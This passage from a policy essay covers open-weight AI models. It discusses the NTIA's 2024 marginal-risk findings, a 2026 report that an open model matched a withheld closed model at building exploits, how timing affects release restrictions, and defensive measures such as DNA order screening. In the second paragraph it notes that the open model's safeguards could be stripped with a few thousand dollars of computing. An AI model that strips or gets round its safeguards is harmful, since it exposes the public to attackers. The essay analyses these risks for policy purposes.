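Another argument is that restricting one model achieves little if others can do the same things. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) therefore focused on marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and other existing technology already pose. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

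The evidence has changed since then, at least for hacking. The House committee chairs cite a September 2026 finding by an American developer that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model. Five months before that finding, Mythos Preview's developer had judged the model too dangerous for general release. The chairs add that removing the open model's safeguards would take only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

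The effect of a restriction therefore depends on its timing. Withholding the first open model with a dangerous capability could delay attackers until another developer publishes an equivalent. Withdrawing one of several similar models would do little, even if every holder cooperated. Each release also strengthens the argument that similar models are already available, so developers who all rely on that argument could together create the availability they cite. Özcan and colleagues want common standards partly because one company can currently publish a model as capable as one that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

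Some protections don't depend on controlling models. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and software makers can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. These measures work against an attacker with B, D1 or a distilled student that nobody has traced, and don't require any derivative's holder to cooperate. Özcan and colleagues want governments to invest in this general kind of preparedness as well as in tiered release.
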